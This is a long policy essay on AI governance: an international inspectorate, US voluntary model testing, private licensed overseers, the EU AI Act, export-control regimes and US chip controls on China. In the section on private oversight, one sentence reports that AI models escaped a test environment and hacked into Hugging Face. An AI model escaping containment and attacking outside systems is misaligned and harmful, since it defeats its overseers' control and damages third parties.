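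Even perfect inspection cannot stop a government that openly breaks the rules. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. A country that expelled AI inspectors could use its data centres the same day. Under the draft, the response would be sanctions and, if those failed, action to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues consider a safer version in which states dismantle their AI chips and the factories that make them, so that a country that left the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to allow the chips so that people could keep the benefits of current AI.

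## The case for national law and private oversight instead

The US government opposes an international inspectorate for AI and all other global AI rules, and wants each country to write its own. President Trump called proposals for international oversight a "globalist scheme" in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, according to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). He also announced that American documents would now call AI "super intelligence", so the term usually means AI in his administration's statements.

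### The American case

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the Security Council the same message a day later. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, as quoted in MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. He said Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI for Americans, and told other governments to do the same for their own people.

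Kratsios had given fuller reasons in New Delhi that February, in his *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026). He argued that AI governance "must be local" because people in different countries need different things from AI. He preferred to update existing rules for particular industries and uses. He also thought a focus on speculative risks protects established companies from competitors and shuts poorer countries out of the AI economy. He cited nuclear power as a warning because, in his view, the world left it unused for decades.

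The argument about accountability is the strongest part of this case. Voters can remove a government whose AI rules they dislike, but not a UN agency. A bad national rule also does its damage in one country, and others can see the results and avoid the mistake. The nuclear example is weaker because national regulators, not the IAEA, license reactors. If excessive caution held nuclear power back, most of that caution came from national governments.

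In a passage quoted in RedState's *Trump* (2026), Trump said his administration would watch AI "closely through the Department of Justice" and that law enforcement could rein it in if necessary. This gives the government a great deal of power over developers, who have little idea how it will use that power.

### What the United States would gain from a treaty

Kratsios argues from principle, but the policy writer Anton Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, explains the American position by national interests. Most frontier developers are American, so Congress or the states could change how they build AI without asking anyone abroad. A leading country sometimes supports international rules to spread its own, so that its companies face familiar requirements everywhere, but Leicht points out that the United States has no AI standard to spread. It wants other things from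 its allies, such as manufacturing, military bases and help with export controls, and prefers to bargain for them one country at a time.

Joining would also be a major concession, because inspectors would need access to developers' secrets, or at least to the agencies that examine them. A treaty would take years to negotiate, and governments would keep changing their minds about what AI is for in the meantime. Leicht's example is the EU AI Act, which began as a technical product law and almost failed once AI became important enough for heads of government to take over the talks.

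Leicht's account explains current policy well, but American interests would change if Congress imposed strict rules at home.

### Voluntary testing before release

The administration favours cooperation with developers over regulation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has testing agreements with five of them. It had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, looking for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But no statute makes the centre permanent, and one director lost the job after four days, amid White House concern about his ties to Anthropic.

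The early-access scheme in the executive order of June 2026 covers models with strong hacking abilities. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) describes how it works. A developer offers a model for evaluation, and officials measure its abilities with a classified benchmark. If the model passes a threshold, the government can use it for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Trump had put off signing because he feared the order would make American companies lose their lead.

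*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials had finalised the testing framework by early August. That took about two months, far less time than a treaty would need. On 29 September the White House announced a further executive order and an accord with the industry. At the announcement, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

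Speed and goodwill are advantages, especially while Congress has passed nothing. The main weakness is that developers can stop taking part. Outsiders also can't judge how strict the tests are. The benchmark is secret, and the White House had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Secrecy keeps useful information from hackers, but it also prevents other countries from adopting the American tests as a standard.

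Voluntary schemes can also leave companies open to favouritism. In Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its say over trusted partners against companies it is in conflict with. The Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A published law would protect companies from this better than a voluntary arrangement does.

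OpenAI has asked for such a law, with mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models and independent audits. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* suggests that OpenAI has commercial motives as well as safety concerns, since large companies can afford the tests more easily and cheap Chinese models might not qualify.

### Private overseers with a public licence

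*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system between voluntary testing and a government regulator. Ball, a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, expects a central AI regulator to work badly. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose incomes AI threatens would lobby it to slow the technology down. Congress would probably underfund it, as it has underfunded BIS, which has outdated computer systems even though both parties support its export controls.

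Ball also opposes leaving AI regulation to the courts. If victims could sue a developer whenever a customer misused its model, judges and juries without technical knowledge would set the first safety standards. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, where people who lose money to a scam cannot sue the phone company.

The proposal works as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a commission of officials and outside experts, which licenses private oversight bodies that have technical skill and are independent of the industry.
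2. Each body publishes its own safety and security standards.
3. Developers decide whether to join, and which body to join.
4. The body certifies developers that meet its standards and audits them once a year.
5. A certified developer gets a "safe harbour". People harmed by someone else's misuse of its model cannot sue it for damages.
6. The developer loses this protection if the body withdraws the certificate, and cannot rely on it after reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent behaviour.
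7. The commission audits the private bodies and can revoke the licence of one that neglects its work.

If a fraudster uses a certified company's model to rob 10,000 people, the victims can sue the fraudster but not the company. They could still sue the company if the model escaped from a test and robbed them without anyone's instruction. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Roytburg reported.

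The obvious objection is that developers could capture the bodies that oversee them. Developers choose their overseer, so a body that wants members has a reason to be lenient. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the financial crisis of 2007–08, when banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. Ball would limit how many of a body's staff could come from the industry and might require staff to sell their shares in AI companies. The main safeguard is that when a body loses its licence, every developer it has certified loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong.

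Suppose the safe harbour is worth $500 million to a developer and a lenient body saves it $20 million a year. The developer should then choose a strict body only if leniency raises the yearly risk of losing protection by more than 4 percentage points. For the scheme to work, then, the commission has to be willing to revoke licences. If most large developers had joined the same body, revoking its licence would expose almost the whole industry to lawsuits, and a government worried about China might well decide against it. One of Ball's optional changes would end the protection above a certain amount of damage, such as $500 million, which would give developers a reason to avoid the worst disasters whatever the commission did.

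British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband made a more basic objection at the Security Council: "We cannot outsource to private companies the first duty of government" (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ball can reply that the government keeps the power to license the overseers. But a developer can decline to join and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits, and the most careless developer may be the one that declines.

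Ball argues that private bodies operate across borders more readily than governments do, which could later make international cooperation easier. This is plausible for audits, because a private body could sign a contract with a developer in Paris or Seoul without a treaty, and the same audit could satisfy customers in several countries. The safe harbour is harder to extend abroad because it comes from national law. An American statute would not stop a French court from awarding damages, so France would have to recognise the certificate in its own law. Ball's plan would therefore still need some consent from states, but much less than a treaty body would.

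### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

The EU AI Act shows how far domestic law can reach without a global institution. It binds companies directly in all 27 member states. Under Article 2, it covers any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that company is based. It also covers foreign providers and users of AI systems whose output is used in the EU. OpenAI and Alibaba must therefore comply if they offer their models in the EU. A developer outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there to deal with the authorities.

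| What the Act covers | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data | August 2025 |
| General-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | August 2025 |
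| High-risk uses, such as hiring software | Manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as lifts | As for other high-risk uses | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

The postponement left the duties on general-purpose models in place, although models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Open-weight models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek-R1 used roughly 4 × 10²⁴, but the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if it is capable enough.

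The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises these models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require a developer to fix, restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers may follow a code of practice to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025 but still has to obey the Act.

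This is much closer to real regulation of frontier developers than anything the UN or the G7 has produced. But its force comes from the size of the European market, and a developer can avoid most of the duties by keeping a model out of Europe. Leicht adds that American pressure has partly held back the EU's efforts. That pressure is hard to reconcile with Kratsios's advice that every government should regulate for its own people.

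### Countries without leverage

A small country can copy the EU's law, but its market is small, so a developer faced with expensive tests could stop selling there and lose little. Leicht thinks even middle powers lack the bargaining power and expertise to constrain the United States or China.

Kratsios proposes that these countries buy American technology, run it in data centres they own and adapt it to their own languages and laws. This would give them control over their data and over how people use AI at home, which would let them address many everyday harms. They would still depend on rules made in Washington or Brussels to govern how an American company trains its next model and what tests it runs first.

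### Harm that crosses borders

Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that individual countries cannot contain the risks of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* asks how sovereignty would protect Americans from a pandemic caused by a pathogen that someone abroad designed with AI. The leading American developers share some of this concern. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for an agreement against using AI to make biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026).

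The best reply is that governments can stop most of these harms where the models are built. Nearly all frontier developers are in the United States and China, so good laws there would protect everyone else without a global regulator. But neither government answers to foreigners, and each may accept a risk that falls mostly on other countries. If either regulates badly, the rest of the world has no remedy.

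Even the Trump administration sees a need for some cooperation. Jacob Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, said in June that officials were talking with allies about joint responses to certain security threats, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026). In September the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for high-risk incidents.

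Leicht expects most international rules to be narrow deals that leaders make in response to a crisis. One model is the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme, which dealt with a single danger and won Chinese and Russian support, though it did not last. Leicht wants experts to draft short, modular agreements now, so that leaders have something sensible to sign when a crisis comes. That could work well for harms that build up gradually, such as repeated cyberattacks, but much less well for a pathogen that spreads before leaders can meet.

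## Whether supplier states can agree on what to control

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would need five suppliers to restrict the same chips, and each would have to trust the others not to sell what it refuses to sell. Supplier states have tried to coordinate in this way since 1949 and did so most closely during the Cold War, when nearly all of them were American allies facing the same adversary.

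### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, was an informal Western group that restricted trade with communist countries from 1949 to 1994. It eventually had 17 members: most of NATO, plus Japan and Australia. Delegates met in Paris and kept lists of controlled arms, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods. Every member had to agree before an item was listed. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to a communist country normally had to ask the committee for an exception, which any other member could veto. The United States could therefore block a Dutch or Japanese company's sale without a law like the foreign direct product rule.

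Even these allies did not cooperate entirely by choice. In a 1951 law, the United States threatened to cut off aid to countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. During the Korean War the members adopted stricter controls for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain dropped the extra restrictions in 1957 because it wanted the trade, and most of the others followed. Each member was also responsible for enforcing the controls on its own companies. In the early 1980s a Toshiba subsidiary sold the Soviet Union machines for shaping quieter submarine propellers, after telling the Japanese authorities that they were simpler models.

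CoCom closed in March 1994 because its target no longer existed. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it in 1996, names no target and included Russia from the start. Its members also gave up the veto over each other's sales. If a member sells a sensitive item that another has recently refused to sell to the same buyer, the seller has to tell the group, but the others can't block the sale.

To change the Wassenaar list, a member proposes an entry, and technical experts from all the member governments negotiate its wording and thresholds during the year. The annual plenary meeting in Vienna then adopts the entry if no member objects, and each member writes it into national law. The process is slow even when everyone agrees. In December 2025, members removed underwater vision and light systems that they no longer considered militarily significant, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's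 *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The change did not reach EU exporters until 20 November 2026.

| | CoCom | Wassenaar Arrangement | Matching national controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 17 Western allies | 42 states, including Russia | Any state that adopts similar entries |
| Who can block a new item | Any member | Any member | Nobody, but a state can leave the item off its own list |
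| Target | Soviet bloc and China | None named | Depends on each state's licensing policy |
| Say over another state's sales | Any member could refuse an exception | None | None, apart from American rules on re-exports |

### Russia's vetoes

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used the consensus rule to keep new technologies off the lists. At Wassenaar, it mainly blocked proposals on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing). Russia also belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, and SIPRI reports that it has vetoed additions there too. The European Commission blamed Russia's behaviour for how few changes the four groups agreed in 2024.

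In January 2024 American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one" that would exclude Russia or work around it. But expulsion takes a unanimous vote, and Russia would not vote for its own removal. An analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, summarised in WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), concluded that Russia values its seat for the status and for the power to block proposals that would harm its interests. The other 41 members could leave and form a new group, but no such proposal has attracted much support.

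China also makes agreement difficult. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and applied to the other three groups, but its applications stalled because members distrusted its record on selling sensitive technology, and Beijing gradually lost interest. Bromley and Maletta of SIPRI suggest reviewing those applications. Admitting China to Wassenaar would give it a veto over any new control on AI chips, which would probably end the chance of agreeing one. Admission might still make sense for addressing dangers that China shares, such as terrorists obtaining the means to make a pathogen.

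The United States, until recently the leading member of all four groups, has also stepped back. In March 2025 the Commerce Department reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back their contacts with foreign governments. Taiwan has never been a member of Wassenaar, so only four of the five suppliers in Belfield's plan can take part in its talks in Vienna.

### What the groups can still do

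The four groups are still working. At the end of 2025 Wassenaar's members updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among other things. None of the changes they announced concerned AI. Many of the changes that the EU added to its own list in 2026 relaxed controls. For example, rechargeable battery cells now need a licence only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350. Russia had little reason to oppose changes like these.

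The Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items, did agree to tighten its control on machines that build DNA and RNA. The control used to cover machines that could make continuous chains of more than 1,500 bases, the chemical units of genetic code, and the threshold is now 500. The Australia Group also decides by consensus, but Russia is not a member. So the consensus rule may be less of an obstacle than Russia's membership, at least for a danger as widely feared as biological weapons.

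SIPRI's best evidence that the groups are useful comes from proposals that Russia vetoed at Wassenaar. Experts there had already worked through the technical details of controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* reports that the veto led a growing number of states, and the EU, to adopt the blocked controls themselves. Wassenaar can evidently still draft controls for states to adopt on their own, but it would do this poorly for AI chips if American experts stayed away and Taiwan had no seat.

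### Matching national controls

The United States created a formal way around the veto in September 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) introduced licence requirements for quantum, chipmaking and 3D-printing items that Wassenaar had not listed. The requirements apply to exports to every country, including close allies, but an exception lets exporters send an item without applying for a licence if the destination country's own controls on it are equivalent to the American ones.

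For instance, an American company that makes cooling systems for quantum computers would need a licence to sell a listed model to an ally without a matching control. Once the ally adopted the control and BIS added the ally to a table on its website, the company could sell there without a licence. The ally's laboratories would get their equipment sooner, but the ally would also have to control its own exports of these systems.

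This is a small working version of jurisdictional certification, with BIS as the certifying body. But BIS checks only a country's export laws, not how that country regulates its own developers.

In the first table, only Italy and Britain qualified for most of the items, while six other countries qualified for some, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. Between two and eight partners had matching controls on any given item. BIS added entries for Denmark, Finland and Japan within two weeks, so the incentive may have worked, although some of these governments were probably preparing controls anyway.

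Under EU law, the Commission could add an item to the common control list only if the member states had accepted a commitment to control it under one of the four groups or a treaty. A Russian veto in Vienna therefore also kept items off the EU list. France, the Netherlands, Germany and several other members responded with national lists. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* points out that these lists could differ in wording, legal form and coverage. As a result, an exporter might need a licence in one member state but not in another.

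On 23 May 2025 the member states confirmed commitments to control the blocked items, even though the groups had not adopted those controls. The Commission used these commitments as the legal basis for its September 2025 update to the EU control list. *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List* (Helder, 2025) lists quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing circuits among the additions.

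A second set of EU-only entries took effect on 20 November 2026. They extend the control on AI chips, which uses total processing performance (TPP), according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update*. TPP is roughly the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers has a TPP of about 15,800 (989 × 16). The 2025 list already covered chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more.

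The new entry covers chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 6,000 if they are designed for data centres and their performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the relevant area of the chip in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 3,000 and a relevant area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 7.5, so it needs a licence. If the area were 600 square millimetres, the density would be 5 and the chip would not need one. The density test covers smaller chips that are powerful for their size, which a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers to get round the main limit.

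### What the workaround gains and loses

The clearest gain is that Russia can no longer stop its opponents from adopting controls. Its veto also doesn't protect its own supplies, because EU sanctions ban exporting anything on the common list to Russia, including the EU-only entries. The EU method is also fairly quick once governments agree. The member states notified the Commission of their second set of commitments on 15 April 2026, and the controls became law seven months later.

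Two governments can list the same machine, however, and still disagree about whether a Chinese factory may have it. Under the 2024 rule, American officials presume they will refuse a licence for countries such as China and Russia. In the EU, national authorities grant the licences. CoCom's members settled such disagreements in committee before the sale, but neither Wassenaar nor the workaround gives anyone that power.

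The workaround also reaches fewer countries. Many states outside the four groups copy the groups' lists, but they have less reason to copy one that a few allies drew up for themselves. American export control law describes multilateral controls as the most effective kind and requires the government to keep trying to get the new items onto the Wassenaar list. The narrower reach matters less for chips than it would for rifles or lasers, because a handful of countries make all the advanced ones.

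Allies can also use export controls for commercial ends more easily when they act among themselves, because no rival has to agree with the reasons. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) reports a finding by the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, that Western governments now use controls on quantum technology partly to shape the future industry. A country deciding whether to match a control would want to know whether it serves a commercial purpose.

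### Encryption as a precedent for software

Software can be sent across a border in seconds, while chips and machines have to be shipped. The best precedent for putting AI models on a control list is encryption software, which scrambles data so only someone with the key can read it.

In the early 1990s the United States classed most encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export mass-market products only if their keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and every extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. Keys of that length once gave foreign customers usable protection, but they soon gave almost none. In 1995 a student in France found one in about eight days with borrowed computing time. In 1998 a purpose-built machine took less than three days to find a 56-bit key, which requires 65,536 times as much work.

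The controls also failed to keep strong encryption inside the United States. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and then dropped the case. Publishers printed PGP's source code in books, which the rules did not restrict, and volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it.

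American companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and online shopping needed strong encryption everywhere. Others argued in court that source code is a form of speech, and a federal appeals court agreed in 2000. By then the government had relaxed its rules, and from January 2000 companies could export strong encryption to most non-government customers after a technical review. Wassenaar's members loosened their common controls in 1998 and again in 2000 but kept some in place, and some encryption products still need a licence.

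Wassenaar's rules also contain a general exemption for software "in the public domain", meaning software that anyone may obtain and pass on. American law treats published software in much the same way, with some special conditions for encryption. An open-weight model would probably qualify for such an exemption. The Biden administration's controls on model weights excluded published weights.

A list entry for weights would therefore apply mainly to companies that already keep their models secret for commercial reasons. It could still stop those companies from selling the weights to a foreign government or moving them to a data centre in a country with poor security. It might also work better than the encryption controls did, because a competent programmer could write strong encryption from a textbook, whereas training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and a lot of money. That advantage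 would last only until another developer published a model of similar ability.

### China's controls on minerals

China has its own export controls. It dominates the supply of several minerals that chip and weapons manufacturers need, including gallium, germanium and the rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets. Since 2023 it has required licences to export a growing number of these minerals. Giovanna Maletta and Fei Su of SIPRI observed in April 2026 that these controls go far beyond the lists of the four groups and cover materials that most states do not consider dual-use.

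The timing of China's export controls suggests retaliation. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, shortly after Washington had expanded its chip restrictions. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, after President Trump announced new tariffs. That October it claimed authority over some goods made abroad with Chinese materials, much as the United States does for goods made with American technology under its foreign direct product rule. In January 2026 it targeted Japan, after the Japanese prime minister's remarks about Taiwan.

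China has since suspended many of these measures as part of a trade truce. It paused the October 2025 controls for a year, then extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. The ban on gallium, germanium and antimony is suspended until 27 January. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) adds that the general licence requirements and a ban on supplying the US military remain.

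China allowed gallium sales to American companies again in return for lower tariffs, which suggests that safety was not its reason for stopping them. American chip controls raise the same doubt, because the Trump administration has used them as leverage in negotiations with Beijing. Each such deal makes it harder to persuade a third country that a control on AI chips is about safety.

Joining a common control also exposes a state to retaliation. In April 2026 China put seven European entities on its control list. It cited arms sales to Taiwan, but it acted one day after the EU announced sanctions on Chinese companies over supplies to Russia. European importers had already complained of slow approvals and demands for details such as photographs of their production lines. A government considering whether to match an American chip control has to consider what its own manufacturers might lose.

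Meanwhile, China presents itself as an opponent of such tactics. It sponsored UN General Assembly resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024 that criticised "undue restrictions" on peaceful technology, especially for developing countries. Many of those countries had complained about export controls long before China took up the issue, so their objections will probably outlast the present trade dispute.

### Why the WTO has not settled the matter

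Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, which should apply here, members may tax exports but generally may not ban or restrict them. In 2012 the United States, the EU and Japan brought a case against Chinese quotas on rare earth exports. China argued that it was conserving a natural resource, lost on appeal in 2014, and dropped the quotas in 2015.

In December 2022, China also filed a WTO complaint against the American chip controls. It asked for consultations, the first stage of a dispute, and no panel has ruled on the complaint. The United States answered that the controls concern national security and that the WTO is the wrong place to discuss them.

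The United States relies on an exception in the main treaty on trade in goods. A member may take any action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including war or another "emergency in international relations". The United States reads this as leaving the decision entirely to the member concerned. In 2019 a panel in a case between Ukraine and Russia disagreed, holding that panels can check whether an emergency exists. Another panel rejected the American security defence of steel tariffs three days before China filed its chip complaint.

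Such rulings currently have little effect on a government that wants to resist them. The losing side can appeal, and a panel's report is not binding while an appeal is pending. The WTO's Appellate Body needs three members to hear a case and has had too few since December 2019, because the United States has blocked new appointments. The United States appealed the steel ruling in January 2023, and nobody can hear that appeal. China could do the same if it lost a US challenge to its mineral controls. China, the EU and Japan have joined a substitute appeals arrangement, but it covers only disputes among its members, and the United States has not joined.

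## Whether chip controls limit who can build advanced AI

Supplier states have a reason to negotiate lists of controlled chips only if the controls limit who can build advanced AI. The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since 2022 and has rewritten its rules almost every year. The controls have made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, but their models are still only months behind American ones.

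### The first rules and the chips Nvidia designed around them

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for sending the most advanced AI chips, and some of the machines that make them, to China. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) recounts these rules and says the agency feared that Chinese military and intelligence services would use AI to design weapons, plan operations and track citizens.

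The rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its chips and lawfully sold them in China as the A800 and H800. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates that Nvidia sold about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s over the following year. The H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100, and DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 on 2,048 H800s.

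In October 2023 BIS replaced its connection speed criterion with total processing performance (TPP) and performance density. A data-centre chip now needs a licence if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the first limit. A lower tier of controls starts at a TPP of 2,400 for chips with lower performance density, and Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, has a TPP just below that.

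Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20 chips before the US government restricted the chip in April 2025. Together, those chips can do only as much arithmetic as about 224,000 H100s. But the H20 has very fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running a finished model. A limit on arithmetic therefore hinders training models more than running them.

The 2023 rule also introduced the licence requirement for Chinese companies outside China. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to the stacks of fast memory that AI chips depend on and to more kinds of chipmaking equipment.

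### The brief control on model weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. Companies based in 18 allied countries could mostly avoid applying for one if they certified that they met certain conditions, and other countries could import limited amounts.

The rule was also the first American rule to control trained models themselves. A company would have needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. BIS reasoned that thieves can copy stolen weights and send them anywhere instantly, so it wanted the best American models stored abroad only under strict security. Foreign customers could still use closed models over the internet, since this doesn't give them the weights.

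The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the formal rescission in November 2026 removed the entry for model weights from the control list. The United States therefore has detailed export rules for chips but no specific export control on the model weights trained on them.

### Selling the H200 to China

The United States restricted exports of the H20 chip to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, after which China restricted imports of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, then made it possible to license exports of a much better chip, the H200.

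Officials previously presumed that they would refuse licences for such chips. They now review applications case by case when the chip has a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies for this review, but its newer B200 is too powerful. An H200 can do more than six times as much arithmetic as an H20 in the same time.

The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips, and the buyer must screen the people who use them remotely. Total shipments of a given chip to China cannot exceed half of what American customers have received. If American customers had received a million H200s, for example, China could buy up to 500,000. That would be more computing power than all the foreign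 AI chips China had legally bought by early 2026, by ChinaTalk's estimate. ChinaTalk reported in April that the first orders were still in "regulatory limbo".

The new policy applies only to chips going to China. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in Shanghai gets a case-by-case review, while officials still refuse by default if the same company wants them in Kuala Lumpur. The rule's conditions cover supply, security and military use, but not how the buyer will test the models it trains.

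### Renting chips abroad

By 2026 exporters were unsure which older rules still applied. The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement for Chinese companies abroad into a new section of the regulations, and the Bureau of Industry and Security had then said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that the 2023 requirement had remained in force throughout.

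That settled who could receive chips, but Chinese companies could also rent them. BIS had long advised that export law did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). As controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand joined the top ten importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Many of the new data centres there served Chinese customers.

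BIS released a rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, days before an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre abroad that they know will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). That is about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each.

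Several provisions make the limit harder to avoid. The rules count the capacity of separate data centres together if they work as one system. An operator needs authorisation if it starts renting to Chinese companies after the chips arrive, even if it did not import the chips. If a data centre can't or won't explain who its customers are, the rules treat the exporter as knowing about the prohibited use. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

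The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient belongs to an American company. BIS says chips sent to these countries are more likely than usual to end up with prohibited users.

An exemption covers systems that only recommend products or content, such as those that choose which videos a user sees next, but not models that generate new content. A Chinese social media company could therefore keep renting American chips for its video feed but would need to move its chatbot elsewhere or find a data centre with a licence.

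The legal basis for the restriction is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests that the agency thought it needed one. Congress has not passed the bill. According to Holland & Knight, BIS also maintains that part of the restriction dates from 2023, because it now reads that year's rule as having always covered chips for a data centre where a Chinese company uses more than half of the computing power. Companies that relied on the earlier advice about cloud services have reason to contest this reading.

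### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk's April 2026 estimate covers all the ways Chinese companies get computing power. Its figures are in H100-equivalents, and the ranges are wide.

| Source of computing power | Central estimate | Range | How ChinaTalk estimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales data from chip companies |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation based on known cases and press reports |
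| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Reported sales multiplied by each chip's stated speed |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation based on known overseas data centres |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

ChinaTalk compares the total, roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with about 20 million from the leading chip designers worldwide, which puts Chinese companies' share at about a seventh. A colleague who separately estimated how much computing power China's models would need arrived at about the same figure. The agreement is reassuring, though both estimates involve a lot of guesswork.

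Remote access is the largest source and the hardest to measure. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say. The estimate includes the data centres that Chinese companies are known to use, mostly in Southeast Asia, plus an allowance for others that nobody has found.

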